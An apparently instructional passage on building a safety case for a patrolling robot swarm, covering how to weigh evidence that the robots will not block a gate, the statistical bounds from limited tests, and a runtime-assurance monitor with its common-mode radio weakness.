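| The team knows the main ways in which the robots could block the gate | A harm map shows a ring, a cluster and a line of robots across the gate | The descriptor hides another pattern |
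| The controller blocks the gate on fewer than 1% of simulated nights | 299 simulated nights without a block | The simulated nights are too much alike |
| Real robots block it no more often than simulated ones | 20 nights in a test yard without a block | Twenty clean nights rule out only rates above 14% |
| Nights in service will resemble the test nights | A survey of the site | Snow, a parked truck or tampering |
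| A monitor will clear the gate if a block begins | 100 staged blocks, all cleared in time | Interference with the monitor's radio |

The map directly supports only the first of these claims. It also helped the team decide which blocks to stage for the monitor. Without the map, the evidence about the controller's failure rate would be the same.

The shortage of physical tests is serious, but the team can fix it with more nights in the test yard. The weakest claim is that nights in service will resemble the test nights, because more tests of the same kind would not strengthen it. Suppose one night in 20 is unlike anything in the tests, and the robots block the gate on half of those nights. They would then block it on at least 2.5% of all nights, even if they never did so on an ordinary night. If someone parking a truck in the wrong place each evening made every night unlike the tests, the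 rate could rise to 50%.

The target is also less demanding than it sounds, because a swarm that blocked the gate on 1% of nights would have about a 97% chance of blocking it at least once in a year. To support a claim of fewer than one block in ten years, the team would need nearly 11,000 nights without a block, all representative of real use.

The monitor can compensate for some of this uncertainty because it doesn't need to recognize the pattern. It measures how many robots are near the gate and how long they stay, then orders them to a parking area. The guidebook calls this approach runtime assurance. A hundred successful tests would support an upper bound of about 3% on the monitor's failure rate. If its failures were independent of the swarm's, a 2.5% chance of a block would fall to less than 0.1%.

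Those failures may be related, however, because radio interference could both disrupt the patrol and stop the monitor's order from reaching the robots. The team could avoid this by giving each robot its own timer and a sensor that recognizes a marker on the gate, so that it leaves without an order. They would then have to stage the ring, the cluster and the line again with the radio off, because robots that all try to leave at once may get in each other's way.
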